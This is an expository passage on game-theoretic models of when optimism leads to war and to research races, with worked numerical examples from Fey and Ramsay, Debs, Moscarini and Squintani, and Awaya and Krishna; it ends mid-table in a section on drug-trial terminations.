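Fey and Ramsay replied in 2011 that Slantchev and Tarar use "optimistic" in two senses. The rival counts as optimistic if it is likely to win a war, whereas the offerer counts as optimistic if it is confident enough that the rival will accept a low offer. They also objected that the second definition makes the argument circular. The threshold k is the belief below which the offerer risks war, so calling every belief below k "optimistic" guarantees that only optimistic offerers risk war.

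The choice of definition matters even in the two-type example. If q is 0.65, the offerer expects about 0.33 from a war and a strong rival expects 0.65. These add up to less than 1, so the two are not mutually optimistic by the bargaining-range definition. But q is still below 0.71, so the offerer makes the low offer and a strong rival fights.

In 2016 Fey and Ramsay pointed out that, oddly, more hope means less war in this model while the offerer is making low offers. War then occurs whenever the rival is strong, so the probability of war is q, which is 70% if the offerer thinks the rival is probably strong and 10% if it thinks the rival is almost certainly weak. The finding is less damaging than it sounds, because an offerer with good reason to be hopeful seldom meets a strong rival. When it does meet one, whether there is a war still depends on how hopeful it is.

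Fey and Ramsay's other objection is that only the offerer is uncertain. The rival knows the true odds, and they don't think a side can be optimistic about odds it knows. So they make the rival uncertain too, by adding a tiny chance that the offerer is slightly stronger than usual. Some weak rivals then fight as well. A slightly stronger offerer wants to demand a little more, but if weak rivals always accepted the higher demand, every offerer would make it. Weak rivals therefore have to refuse it some of the time. (The proof assumes that a rival takes an unexpectedly high demand as a sign of strength.) As the added uncertainty shrinks, the chance of war with a weak rival approaches zero. The objection defeats the claim that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic, but the trade-off itself still holds.

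Wars without mutual optimism are harder to dismiss when both sides are equally uncertain. In the earlier example of good and poor armies, but with war now costing each side 0.05, a country with poor troops has to make an offer without knowing which kind its rival has. To satisfy a rival that had good troops and knew the country's were poor, it would have to settle for 0.25. If it demands just under 0.55 instead, a rival with poor troops will accept, and one with good troops will fight a war worth 0.15 to the country. The higher demand yields about 0.35 on average, which is more than 0.25, so the country takes the risk. If the rival's troops are good, the two go to war even though their own estimates of victory, 0.35 and 0.65, add up to 1.

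The gap is more striking in Fey and Ramsay's example, where the bargaining range is empty for only 2% of pairs of countries, but about three-quarters of pairs fight in the equilibrium they derive. This happens because each offer now also reveals something about the country making it. Stronger countries demand more to show their strength, slightly weaker ones imitate them, and the demands become too large even for rivals that are not very hopeful. Fey and Ramsay prove that when both sides have private information about strength, the one-offer model guarantees peace only if even the strongest rival would rather surrender the whole prize than fight. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) go further and conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when one side knows something about the balance of power that the other doesn't.

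Slantchev and Tarar show that an offerer can draw every correct inference and still rationally risk war, because an offer certain to be accepted would concede too much. They also concede that the 2007 theorem is mathematically correct. Fey and Ramsay show that optimism on both sides does not distinguish crises that end in war from those that end peacefully. These findings conflict only if a cause of war must be present in every war and absent from every crisis that ends peacefully. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, points out that no accepted cause of war meets that standard. He asks instead whether mutual optimism makes war more likely.

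### Learning from offers and battles

In the one-offer model, a refusal leads to a war that settles everything at once. But in most real wars the two sides fight for a while and then negotiate, so the offerer can learn from battles as well as from refusals.

In the earlier example, a skirmish could take place after the rival refuses the lowest offer and before the offerer makes its final one. A very strong rival wins the skirmish with probability 3/4, and a moderately strong one with probability 1/2. If the rival wins, the odds that it is very strong rise from 0.9 to 1.35, a probability of 0.57. This is just above the 5/9 threshold, so the offerer offers 0.65 and the fighting stops. If the rival loses, the probability drops to 0.31 and the offerer offers 0.4.

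An offerer learns different things from a refusal and a battle. Suppose it had fought the skirmish without first making an offer, and that a weak rival would win with probability 1/4. After losing, the offerer would put the chance of a very strong rival at 47%, almost the same as after the refusal. But it would also see a 19% chance that the rival was weak and got lucky, a possibility the refusal had ruled out.

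Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, builds a full model of a state that learns in this way. It doesn't know whether its rival is weak, moderately strong or very strong in battle, but the rival does. The two take turns making offers and fight a battle after every refusal, until they settle or one of them collapses. If both are patient enough, the war goes as follows:

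1. The uninformed state makes an offer that only a weak rival accepts.
2. After a battle, a moderately strong rival makes a counteroffer that the uninformed state accepts. A very strong rival makes a demand that it knows the other side will refuse, in order to show its strength.
3. After a second battle, the uninformed state makes an offer that a very strong rival accepts.

The terms depend on who won the earlier battles, and those results can conflict with the evidence from refused offers. A rival may refuse an offer, which suggests strength, and then lose the next battle, which suggests weakness. The uninformed state still doesn't think the rival is weak, because a weak rival would have accepted the offer, but it becomes more hopeful that the rival is only moderately strong and asks for more. Slantchev concludes that combat may reveal less than the willingness to engage in it.

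Two earlier models were simpler. In Filson and Werner's 2002 model, only the uninformed state makes offers, and battles use up limited resources and can shift the military advantage. Slantchev notes that they solve it only for a case with at most two battles, and *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (Filson and Werner 2007) describes their earlier settings as simple. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004) treats war as a costly process in which either state may collapse, and allows for uncertainty about either the cost of fighting or the distribution of power. According to Slantchev's summary of a 2001 draft of Powell's model, the uninformed state makes larger and larger offers until its rival accepts one.

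Beliefs should converge in models like these because a weak rival finds it hard to keep pretending to be strong. Each refusal leads to another battle, which a weak rival tends to lose. Slantchev's "principle of convergence" holds that fighting stops being useful once it reveals nothing new. The two sides only need to agree on how likely each outcome is, not on who would win. By the same reasoning, a state can start a war it doesn't expect to win. A weak state may gain from a short war followed by a settlement if its stronger opponent slightly overrates it.

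How quickly beliefs converge depends on what the offerer is unsure about. Suppose both sides know that a war would be even and would cost the offerer 0.1, but the offerer doesn't know whether it would cost the rival 0.05 or 0.25. Offering 0.45 satisfies either type and leaves the offerer 0.55, more than the 0.4 it would get by fighting. Because this generous offer beats fighting either type, the offerer has little reason to hold out for long. If it is unsure about the rival's strength instead, a generous offer can leave it worse off than war. An offerer that gives 0.65 to a weak rival keeps only 0.35, when fighting would have been worth 0.65. Debs explains that in later models this difference determines how long wars last. If the sides can make offers in rapid succession, doubt about the rival's costs leads to almost immediate peace, whereas doubt about its strength can keep them fighting.

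Convergence can also fail. *Slow to Learn*, an article on wars of conquest, models uncertainty about how far one side wants to conquer the other. Even when the two sides bargain while they fight, that side's behavior does not fully reveal its aims. Slantchev's own result depends partly on a rule that whoever refuses an offer must make a counteroffer, which speeds up learning. Racers follow no such rule, and many never make each other an offer. They have to learn from test results, launches and product releases, which, like battles, are affected by luck.

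### Two reasons to fight in 1914

In all these models, the offerer can learn from a refusal because stronger rivals are more likely to refuse. Debs argues that this inference becomes much weaker when a rival might have another reason to fight. A state may attack because it has favourable information about the balance of power, or because it is highly resolved and will fight even though it expects to lose. Its opponent sees the attack but cannot tell which of these reasons led to it.

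The example of good and poor armies shows how this can keep both sides confident. As before, an even split is available and war costs 0.1. Suppose that some countries find the settlement intolerable and will fight with either kind of troops. A country with good troops should fight only if it puts its chance of winning above 0.6, so it must put the chance that a willing rival also has good troops below 2/3. If no countries are resolved in this way, every willing rival has good troops and the country settles. But if 60% are resolved, then out of 100 rivals, all 50 with good troops fight, and so do 30 of the 50 with poor troops. The chance that a willing rival has good troops is then only 50/80, or about 0.63, so the country puts its chance of winning at about 0.61 and fights. If its rival also has good troops and reasons the same way, their estimates add up to more than 1.2, even though both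 have drawn the correct inference.

Fey and Ramsay's proof no longer applies, because a resolved country fights without expecting to get more of the prize than the settlement would give it. With these numbers, more than half of all countries would have to be resolved. If war cost only 0.05, just over a fifth would be enough.

Debs sees this pattern in the July Crisis of 1914. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, which was certain to bring on a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in victory and preferred war because their resolve was high. German leaders therefore had no need to conclude that Russia had discovered some military advantage, whereas the simple account implies that they should have taken its willingness to fight as bad news about their own chances.

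He adds that leaders have reason to discount an enemy's public predictions of a quick victory. A government that fights out of resolve will still claim to expect success, because the claim motivates its troops and protects its leader's honour. The celebrations are weaker evidence of optimism than they may appear. Debs says German and French leaders celebrated because they thought Russia's decision justified their own plans to attack. Leaders could welcome such a justification whatever they thought of their chances.

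The 1914 argument treats war as a single event. Debs later extended it to a war with two rounds, in which the first may end in victory or stalemate. A strong country and a weak one are each unsure of the other's capabilities and resolve. The strong country makes a harsh offer, hoping that its enemy will collapse in the first round and that it won't have to make concessions later. The weak country refuses, hoping to survive that round and then find that its enemy lacks the resolve to continue. Debs's main example is the Pacific War of 1941–45. Japan and the United States could agree that America was far stronger and still each see a path to victory, because Japan was betting that American resolve would give out and the United States was betting that Japan would collapse early.

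## When one side alone can start the contest

Neither player in the dice game could make the other play. Fey and Ramsay drop that condition in their 2019 paper, so either country can start a war. If its rival attacks, a country will be at war whatever it does. Its own choice matters only if the rival holds back, so it should decide as if it faced the kind of rival that holds back.

Suppose Alice and Bob must play whenever either of them wants to, and that both start by choosing to play on a 4, 5 or 6. Alice has a 3. If Bob wants to play, her answer changes nothing, so she should consider only the rolls on which he would decline: 1, 2 and 3. Her 3 beats two of these and ties with the other, so she expects to gain 2/3 − c and chooses to play. Bob reasons the same way, so now only players with a 1 or a 2 decline. Against those rolls, a 2 wins half the time and ties half the time, so players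 with a 2 choose to play as well. Only players with a 1 still decline, so the two play on 35 of the 36 possible rolls, whereas they never played when either could refuse.

In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2008) prove a general version in which each side privately knows its strength and the stronger side always wins. The two sides never compromise in equilibrium, even if winning is only slightly better than compromising and losing is a disaster. One of their examples is two firms that could share a market but can each start a research race to monopolize it.

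Economists apply the same reasoning to auctions and elections. *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (Thaler and Imas, 2025) describes the winner's curse, which oil company engineers noticed when the drilling rights they won kept falling short of expectations. The companies won only where their own geologists had been unusually hopeful. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that an uninformed voter may do better to abstain, even if voting is free, because her vote may change the result only by cancelling out an informed one.

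### Two confident countries that stay at peace

Fey and Ramsay's first example uses the poison-gas countries described earlier. Type A has gas, type B has only masks and type C has neither, and all three are equally likely. If both countries hold back, each gets half the prize. Each country's chance of winning depends on both types:

| Own type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average over all rivals | Average over B and C only |
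|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

Judged by their averages over all rivals, types A and B are optimistic if war costs less than 1/15, and type C never is.

In the only equilibrium, A attacks while B and C hold back. Because A always attacks, a country's own choice matters only against B and C, so only the last column is relevant. If war costs 0.05, attacking is worth (0.3 + 0.9)/2 − 0.05 = 0.55 to A, more than the settlement. For B and C it is worth (0.5 + 0.5)/2 − 0.05 = 0.45, less than the settlement. When both sides had to agree to fight, learning that the rival was willing lowered a gas-armed country's estimate of its chance of winning from 0.57 to 0.4. When one side alone can start the war, the same country decides as if that chance were 0.6.

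There is no other equilibrium, because each choice follows from the one before. C's chance of winning is never better than even, so C holds back. A then gains enough from attacking C to outweigh anything it might lose by attacking A or B, so A attacks. That leaves B with only even fights to start, so B holds back.

| | Rival is A | Rival is B | Rival is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | war, both optimistic | war, both optimistic | war, only A optimistic |
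| **B** | war, both optimistic | peace, both optimistic | peace, only B optimistic |
| **C** | war, only A optimistic | peace, only B optimistic | peace, neither optimistic |

Two B countries stay at peace even though both are optimistic. B is optimistic because it has a 0.7 chance of winning against A, but A will attack it anyway, so B gains nothing by attacking first. A and C go to war without both being optimistic, since C expects to do badly but has to fight anyway.

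The peace between the two B countries depends on neither knowing exactly what the other has. Fey and Ramsay argue that if one of two optimistic countries had full information, they would go to war. Suppose country 1 could see exactly what its rival had. If country 1 had gas, it would stop attacking masked rivals, because it would know that the odds were against it. A masked country 2's choice would then matter against all three types. Its chance of winning would go back up to 0.57, and it would attack. Two B countries would therefore go to war, even though country 1 would know that the odds were even.

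### War between pessimists

In the second example, C has a weakness that both A and B can exploit, and every other match is even:

| Own type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average over all rivals | Average over C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If war costs more than 0.05, no type is optimistic, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone holds back. If the cost is also below 0.15, there is another equilibrium in which A and B attack. Suppose the cost is 0.1. If an A country expects other A and B countries to attack, its own choice matters only against C. Attacking C is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, so it attacks. The calculation is the same for B. For C, attacking another C is worth only 0.4, so it holds back. War follows unless both countries are type C, so its probability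 is 8/9. In the first example, where there was more optimism, it was 5/9.

Every type does worse in this equilibrium than in the peaceful one, where each would get 0.5. A and B expect 0.45 on average, and C expects 0.33. But an A country that held back on its own would expect slightly less, about 0.43, because it would still have to fight A and B countries and would give up its advantage over C.

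Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If war costs 0.1, A gains by attacking only if it expects A and B rivals to attack more than three-quarters of the time. Below that, too many of the rivals that hold back are A's equals, and A would lose more by starting even fights with them than it would gain by attacking C. Restraint can be as ambiguous as the decision to attack is in Debs's account of 1914. If more than a quarter of A and B countries refused on principle to start a war, holding back would no longer be a reliable enough sign of weakness, and the others would hold back too.

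### One optimist is enough

Fey and Ramsay prove two general results for contests that either side can start. They consider equilibria in which no type chooses at random.

The first is that every equilibrium carries some risk of war if even one possible type of one country is optimistic. If peace were certain, that type would receive only its settlement and could do better by attacking, so certain peace is not an equilibrium. The optimistic type need not be the one that attacks, as B shows in the first example. If no type is optimistic, a peaceful equilibrium exists, but a violent one may exist too, as the second example shows.

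The second result is that mutual optimism is never necessary for war. Any equilibrium with war includes some situation in which war occurs and at least one side is not optimistic. Suppose instead that war came only when both sides were optimistic. A country about to enter such a war can't tell its situation apart from certain others, some of which may end in peace. In the peaceful ones, it could have attacked and chose not to, so attacking there must be worth no more to it, on average, than settling. Since it is optimistic on average across all the situations it can't tell apart, it must expect to gain from fighting in those that end in war. The same is true of its rival. Averaged over all the wars, both sides would then do better by fighting than by settling, which is the same contradiction that ruled out war when both sides had to agree to it. The result also holds for leaders who ignore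 bad news, within the limits on error described earlier.

In their 2011 version, Fey and Ramsay compare mutual optimism to two students sharing an office in which either can switch on the light. Someone who sees a lit office with both students inside might think it takes two to light it, but seeing another lit office with only one student inside would show that one is enough.

But mutual optimism can still make war more likely. In the first example, war occurs in three of the four pairings in which both sides are optimistic, in two of the four in which only one is, and in none in which neither is. War is correlated with optimism here because A is both optimistic and willing to attack. B is equally optimistic but never starts a war, so an observer could not tell which crises were dangerous by counting optimists.

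### How far the argument applies to a race

Fey and Ramsay write about war and do not extend these results to races. Carrillo and Palfrey do include a research race, but they assume that the firm that starts it draws the other in on equal terms. In practice a firm can hold back while its rival races, and will then probably lose. Its choice therefore matters whatever the rival does:

| Contest | If the rival goes ahead | If the rival holds back | Decide as if the rival |
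|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | own choice decides whether they fight | no fight either way | is a type that goes ahead |
| Either can start | war either way | own choice decides whether they fight | is a type that holds back |
| Race | the choice is to compete or fall behind | the choice is to share or try to win | could be either type |

A racer has to weigh both cases. Let r be the chance that the rival races. The expected gain from racing, compared with holding back, is

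r × (a − s) + (1 − r) × (b − h)

Here a is the value of racing against a rival that races, and s is the value of holding back while that rival races. If the rival means to hold back, racing is worth b and joint restraint is worth h. In the war game a equals s, because a country facing an attacker gets the same war whether it attacks or holds back. The first term therefore disappears, and only rivals that mean to hold back affect the choice. In a race, s is usually much lower than a.

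This can change the outcome. In the poison-gas example, suppose that racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.05 and that a country gets nothing if its rival races alone. Suppose also that a rival that had meant to hold back joins as soon as it sees the other racing. If only A races, a B country has a one-in-three chance of facing a racer. Against that rival, B gets 0.65 by racing and 0 by holding back. Against the others, it gets 0.45 by racing and 0.5 by holding back. On average B gains about 0.18 by racing, so it races. C then races too, because even a 0.1 chance of beating A is worth more than the 0.05 it loses by racing. With these numbers, the only equilibrium is for everyone to race, so a country learns nothing about a rival's type by seeing it race.

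B would hold back while A races only if the loser kept more than 0.55 of the prize, which is more than it gets under joint restraint.

The pessimists' example changes less. Restraint is still an equilibrium if each side is sure the other will hold back, but much less suspicion is enough to upset it. With a cost of 0.1 and a loser who gets nothing, A and B should race once they expect A and B rivals to race more than 15% of the time, instead of 75%.

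Restraint also depends on how quickly a rival can respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer it takes others to see a firm's progress, the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly. If a head start raised B's chance against another B from 0.5 to 0.6, racing would be worth 0.55. B would then race even if it were certain that its rival was another B holding back.

A danger that both sides share works in the opposite direction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that might pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The loser risks subordination to the winner, and losing control of the technology would harm both. Suppose, in the poison-gas race, that both countries lose a further 0.1 on average if anyone races. Even A and B now value racing at about 0.42, so no type is optimistic any longer, and universal restraint becomes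 an equilibrium. But universal racing also remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to race faces the shared danger whether or not it races too, so the danger, however large, gives it no reason to stay out.

This last step assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which is doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition could lead programmers to loosen restraints on their systems. A country might then hold back even against a racing rival, but only if the harm added by its own entry exceeded the value of joining, which is about 0.32 for C and 0.52 for A and B when every rival races. The same paper suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

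## What it means that a rival is still in

For much of a race, a firm may learn only that its rival has not quit. This is bad news if the firm wins by outlasting its rival, because each month that the rival stays makes it look harder to outlast. In a race to solve a problem first, it can be good news, because the rival may have evidence that the problem is solvable.

### Outlasting a rival

In a war of attrition, both sides pay to stay in, and the one that stays longer wins. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, treat it as an auction. Each bidder receives a private signal about the value of the prize and decides how much to spend before giving up. The bidder willing to spend more wins, but spends only as much as the loser did, because the contest ends when the loser quits. If the two signals are not too closely related, there is an equilibrium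 in which bidders with higher signals stay longer. The longer a rival stays, therefore, the more low signals the other side can rule out.

In the simplest case, each side knows exactly what the prize is worth to it, and this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under Krishna and Morgan's formula, a bidder with value x then stays until it has spent −ln(1 − x) − x. Here is how the contest looks to a bidder with a value of 0.8 if its rival doesn't quit:

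| Spent so far by each side | Rivals that would have quit by now | Bidder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.80 |
| 0.19 | those with values below 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | those with values below 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.81 | those with values below 0.8 | 0 |

The bidder can't recover what it has already spent, so it carries on as its chances fall, provided one more small payment is worthwhile. When rivals with a value of 0.5 are about to quit, spending another 0.01 gives it a 2% chance that the rival will leave, which is worth 0.016 to this bidder. By the time rivals with a value of 0.8 are about to quit, that chance has fallen to 1.25%, which is worth exactly 0.01, so the bidder stops. It has then spent slightly more than the prize is worth to it.

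A rival's persistence may also suggest that the prize is valuable, as Krishna and Morgan's general model allows. But this gives a bidder little extra reason to stay in, because the bidder wins the prize only if the rival quits, and quitting reveals that the rival's signal was lower than its persistence had suggested.

### Encouragement from a rival

In a research race, a firm doesn't have to wait for its rival to leave. Suppose two firms are working on a project that is good with probability 0.5. If it is good, either firm may succeed at any time, and if it is bad, neither ever will. Each firm first runs a private test, which gives a favourable result with probability 0.8 if the project is good and 0.3 if it is bad. A firm with an unfavourable result believes that the project is good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.35), or about 0.22. Learning the rival's result would change its belief a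 great deal:

| Own result | Belief before learning the rival's result | If the rival's was favourable | If the rival's was unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Favourable | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

If only firms with favourable results race, seeing a rival in the race nearly doubles a pessimistic firm's belief that the project is good, which can be enough to bring the firm in. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a year of research costs 5, and a good project gives each firm a 20% chance of success per year. A firm then breaks even at a belief of 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 5. The pessimistic firm would not start on its own evidence but would start after seeing its rival do so. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, say that such imitation is very common in real research races.

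Two firms with favourable results encourage each other, and both raise their probability that the project is good from 0.73 to 0.88. The two armies with good troops had to lower their estimates when they met because only one could win, but both firms can be right that the project is good, and their confidence can even be common knowledge. They still can't both expect to win. If they are equally fast, each has at most a 0.44 chance of winning.

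Both firms may therefore race while understanding their situation, which raises the question of why they don't strike a deal instead. In the simplest model, they would gain nothing from one. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) shows that if two equally able firms hold the same belief about a good-or-bad project, a single owner would run both laboratories for exactly as long as the competing firms do. War destroys something that a settlement would save, but here every month of work by either firm adds to the chance of success. The result depends on each firm working at a fixed pace. In models where firms choose how much to spend, they usually spend too much trying to beat each other.

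### When to quit

Moscarini and Squintani study a race between two firms that can't see each other's evidence. A firm's success rate depends on its own efficiency, which both firms know, and on the project's promise, which neither knows. Each firm receives one private signal about the project's promise before the race. It then pays a constant cost to stay in, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm that quits can't return. Each firm sees only whether its rival is still in and whether anyone has won, and both become more pessimistic as time passes without a success.

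In the equilibria they study, a firm with a better signal stays longer. A firm whose rival is still in quits when

b × E(success rate | own signal, rival's signal above its quitting level, no success yet) = c

Here b is the prize, c is the cost of staying in for one unit of time, and E is the expected value given the information after the bar. The rival's "quitting level" is the signal that would make it leave at a given moment. This level rises over time, so the longer the rival stays in, the better its signal must be. This assumes that the rival would quit if its evidence were bad enough.

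The rule does not depend on the danger that the rival will win first. Moscarini and Squintani (2007) explain why in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to pay for one more day. If its rival succeeds that day, the firm loses the day's costs, just as it would if nobody succeeded. The rival lowers the firm's expected profit from the race, but it doesn't make the next day's work less worthwhile.

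The rule also leaves out the hope that the rival will quit, which is the only reason to stay in a war of attrition. A firm about to quit this race would gain nothing from its rival's departure, because it would take the departure as bad news and leave too.

### The survivor's curse

Moscarini and Squintani work through an example that has a convenient interpretation. Suppose each firm's signal is the time that a pilot experiment took to succeed, and past experience with similar projects is worth one success in four years of work. If both firms knew both pilot times, their best estimate of the yearly success rate would be the number of successes divided by the total time worked:

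3 / (4 + both pilot times + total years worked by both firms since)

Suppose a year of research costs a quarter of the prize, so a firm breaks even at an estimate of 0.25. If each pilot took two years and the firms shared this information, they would both quit after racing for two years, when the total reached 12 years.

When the pilots are secret, both firms stay in the race for about 2.56 years. Near the end, each firm knows only that its rival's pilot was quick enough to keep the rival in, and such a pilot is on average quicker than its own. Each is therefore encouraged by the other's staying, though neither is better informed or more hopeful than the other.

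Now suppose one firm's pilot took 2 years and its rival's took 2.2. The rival quits after about 2.42 years. Just before then, the first firm's estimate is 0.254, and it plans to stay for about seven more weeks. The timing of the rival's exit reveals the rival's pilot time exactly, so the first firm's estimate falls to 0.230. The first firm quits at once and wishes it had left six months earlier, when the combined evidence fell below the break-even point.

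Moscarini and Squintani prove that the survivor's curse, in which a rival's exit makes a firm regret having stayed, always occurs when the rival leaves shortly before the firm planned to. By then the firm barely expects to break even, and that estimate assumes the rival's signal is above the level at which it would quit. The exit shows that the signal was exactly at that level. Staying was still not an error, because the firm's estimate was right on average across all the rivals that might still have been in.

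The opposite regret, called the quitter's curse, comes from leaving too soon. Suppose a rival's pilot took four years and the other firm's took only six months. The rival quits after about 1.21 years, and the other firm carries on alone until about year 2.29. Had the rival known about the six-month pilot, it would have stayed until year 1.75. The total amount of research is the same either way, but one firm does some of it alone and later than the two would have done it together. The 2007 version finds that, if society is impatient enough for results, such delays outweigh the extra research that the survivor's curse produces, so secrecy slows innovation.

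A rival that never starts is even worse news. With these numbers, a firm stays out if its pilot took longer than about 5.9 years. If only one firm starts, it can count just two successes, one from past experience and one from its own pilot, against at least 9.9 years of work. Its estimate is at most about 0.20, so it gives up immediately, even if its own pilot succeeded on the first day. The 2007 version proves that this always happens in its example when the two firms have the same costs, prizes and efficiency.

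These inferences also change how a firm's decision to stay affects its rival. In a war of attrition, staying discourages the rival and may drive it out, but in a research race it can encourage the rival to stay. The same problem can arise in a declining market, where a firm would often like its competitor to leave. *Exit Dilemma* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024) models two firms in such a market that learn privately how fast demand is falling. A firm may do best to leave, because staying would give its rival "too optimistic news" and make the rival stay longer.

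### What a joint exit reveals

If both signals were public, neither firm would learn anything from the other's exit. Each would stay until it could no longer break even, so two firms with different costs would almost always leave at different times, with the less efficient firm going first.

With private signals, the more efficient firm may leave first if its evidence is much worse. Two quite different firms may also leave almost together, when the exit of one sets off the survivor's curse in the other. Moscarini and Squintani suggest using exit times to test for private information. If firms with different costs and efficiency abandon a line of research at the same time, they probably had private information about its promise, as did two very similar firms that leave at very different times.

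However, public bad news can also make everyone leave together. Moscarini and Squintani mention fifth-generation computing, a 1980s attempt to build massively parallel computers. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States, Britain's Alvey team and the European ESPRIT programme all took part. All had abandoned the approach by the early 1990s. These were very different organisations, so their joint exit fits the pattern. But the few machines they produced had visibly failed in the market, so each team might have given up without learning anything from the others' decisions.

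Awaya and Krishna give an example in which one firm clearly left first. Around 2006, Sony and a joint venture between Canon and Toshiba were competing to develop emission displays, a new kind of television screen. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and the other firms soon followed. This sequence looks more like the survivor's curse, though a setback that affected all the firms could still explain it.

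### How the less informed firm can win

Awaya and Krishna model an established firm and a startup that differ only in how accurately they can judge whether a project is good. The firm with poorer evidence has more to learn from its rival, and they show that this can outweigh the advantage of having better evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the established firm's test gives the right answer 80% of the time and the startup's 70%. The project is again good with probability 0.5, and the break-even belief is still 0.25. In one equilibrium, the race goes as follows unless somebody succeeds first:

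| Established firm's result | Startup's result | Belief if both results were known | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.90 | both stay for 8.3 years |
| good | bad | 0.63 | both stay for 4.1 years |
| bad | good | 0.37 | only the startup races, for 2.8 years |
| bad | bad | 0.10 | neither races |

After a bad result, the established firm's belief is 0.20, so it stays out. The startup learns this immediately. It leaves as well if its own result was also bad, but carries on alone if it was good.

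The established firm could also try to learn from the startup, but it would have to wait too long. If it entered the race despite its bad result, the startup would conclude that the result had been good and would stay for at least 4.1 years, whatever its own evidence. After that long without a success, even a good result from the startup would not justify continuing. The established firm therefore does better to leave at the start.

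With these numbers, the startup wins about 21% of the time and the established firm about 18%. Without a competitor, the established firm would succeed 37% of the time and the startup 33%. The startup's advantage comes entirely from the cases in which it races and the established firm stays out.

Awaya and Krishna confirm this explanation with a version of the model in which exits are secret. The firms then can't learn from each other, and the better-informed firm earns more. Even when exits are public, each firm's profit rises with the accuracy of its own test, so neither would gain by making its own information worse. The equilibrium that favours the startup is the only one when the gap in accuracy is large enough, but when the two firms are almost equally accurate, there is also one that favours the established firm.

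The startup's own result was good, so even after taking the competitor's exit into account, its belief is still 0.37, which is high enough to continue. An outsider could easily mistake it for an overconfident firm because it carries on after a better-informed competitor has given up.

### A near goal or a strong rival

In Moscarini and Squintani's model, a rival's persistence is evidence only about the project, because everything else that affects the rival's decision, including its efficiency, is public. If a firm doesn't know how efficient its rival is, it again has to work out whether the rival is staying in because it is capable or because it thinks the goal is near.

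Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, describes a similar conflict when a rival makes a discovery partway through a race. The discovery puts the rival ahead, but it also suggests that the project is easier than it looked: "If you can do that, why not me?" The relative size of the two effects determines whether the firm has become more or less likely to succeed. (The answer can change if firms are able to hide such discoveries, as *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) shows.)

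The answer also depends on what the firm is deciding. If it pays as it goes and can quit at any time, its decision to spend for another month depends only on its own success rate, which a strong rival doesn't lower. But if the rival might be staying because it is strong, its presence is weaker evidence that the project is good. Its lack of success may also be stronger evidence against the project, because a project is less likely to be good if a fast laboratory has failed at it for years than if a slow one has.

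If the firm has to pay for most of the project in advance, it needs to know its overall chance of winning. Suppose that someone will eventually succeed if the project is good, and let s be the firm's chance of beating the rival in that case. The firm's chance of winning is s × P(good | rival stays) if the rival stays, and P(good | rival leaves) if the rival leaves. The rival's presence is therefore good news if

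s > P(good | rival leaves) / P(good | rival stays)

A rival takes some of the firm's chance of winning, so its presence helps only if it raises the firm's belief in the project enough to make up for this. In the earlier example, with two equally fast firms, s is 0.5. A firm with an unfavourable test result has a 0.22 chance of winning if its rival stays and only 0.08 if the rival leaves. For a firm with a favourable result, the chances are almost the same, 0.44 and 0.43. A firm that was already 95% sure of the project would have a 0.49 chance if the rival stayed and 0.84 if it left. The more a firm already believes in a project, the less encouragement it can get from a rival, and the more it should prefer to be alone.

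Private information about strength can reverse the effect. Suppose the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the rival is equally likely to be ordinary or strong. The firm has an even chance of beating an ordinary rival to a reachable goal, but only a one-in-four chance of beating a strong one. Here are two possible patterns of behaviour:

| Project and rival | Chance the rival stays, if the project matters most | Chance the rival stays, if strength matters most |
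|---|---|---|
| Good project, strong rival | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Good project, ordinary rival | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bad project, strong rival | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Bad project, ordinary rival | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the project matters most, seeing the rival stay raises the firm's belief in the project from 0.5 to 0.77. The firm then has a 0.28 chance of winning, compared with 0.17 if the rival leaves. If strength matters most, the belief rises only to 0.55, and the firm has a 0.17 chance of winning, compared with 0.44 if the rival leaves. Seeing the rival stay therefore makes the firm more confident in the project in both cases, but improves its chance of winning only when the project matters most.

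Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured the two effects in drug development between 1997 and 2014. He looked at projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, and asked whether firms were more likely to abandon them after a competitor's drug failed. Two drugs may treat the same disease, use the same biological mechanism, or both, so he could separate the loss of a competitor from the bad news about a technology:

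| What the failed drug had in common | What its failure means for the firm | Change in the rate at which firms abandoned projects |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease only | less competition | no change on average |
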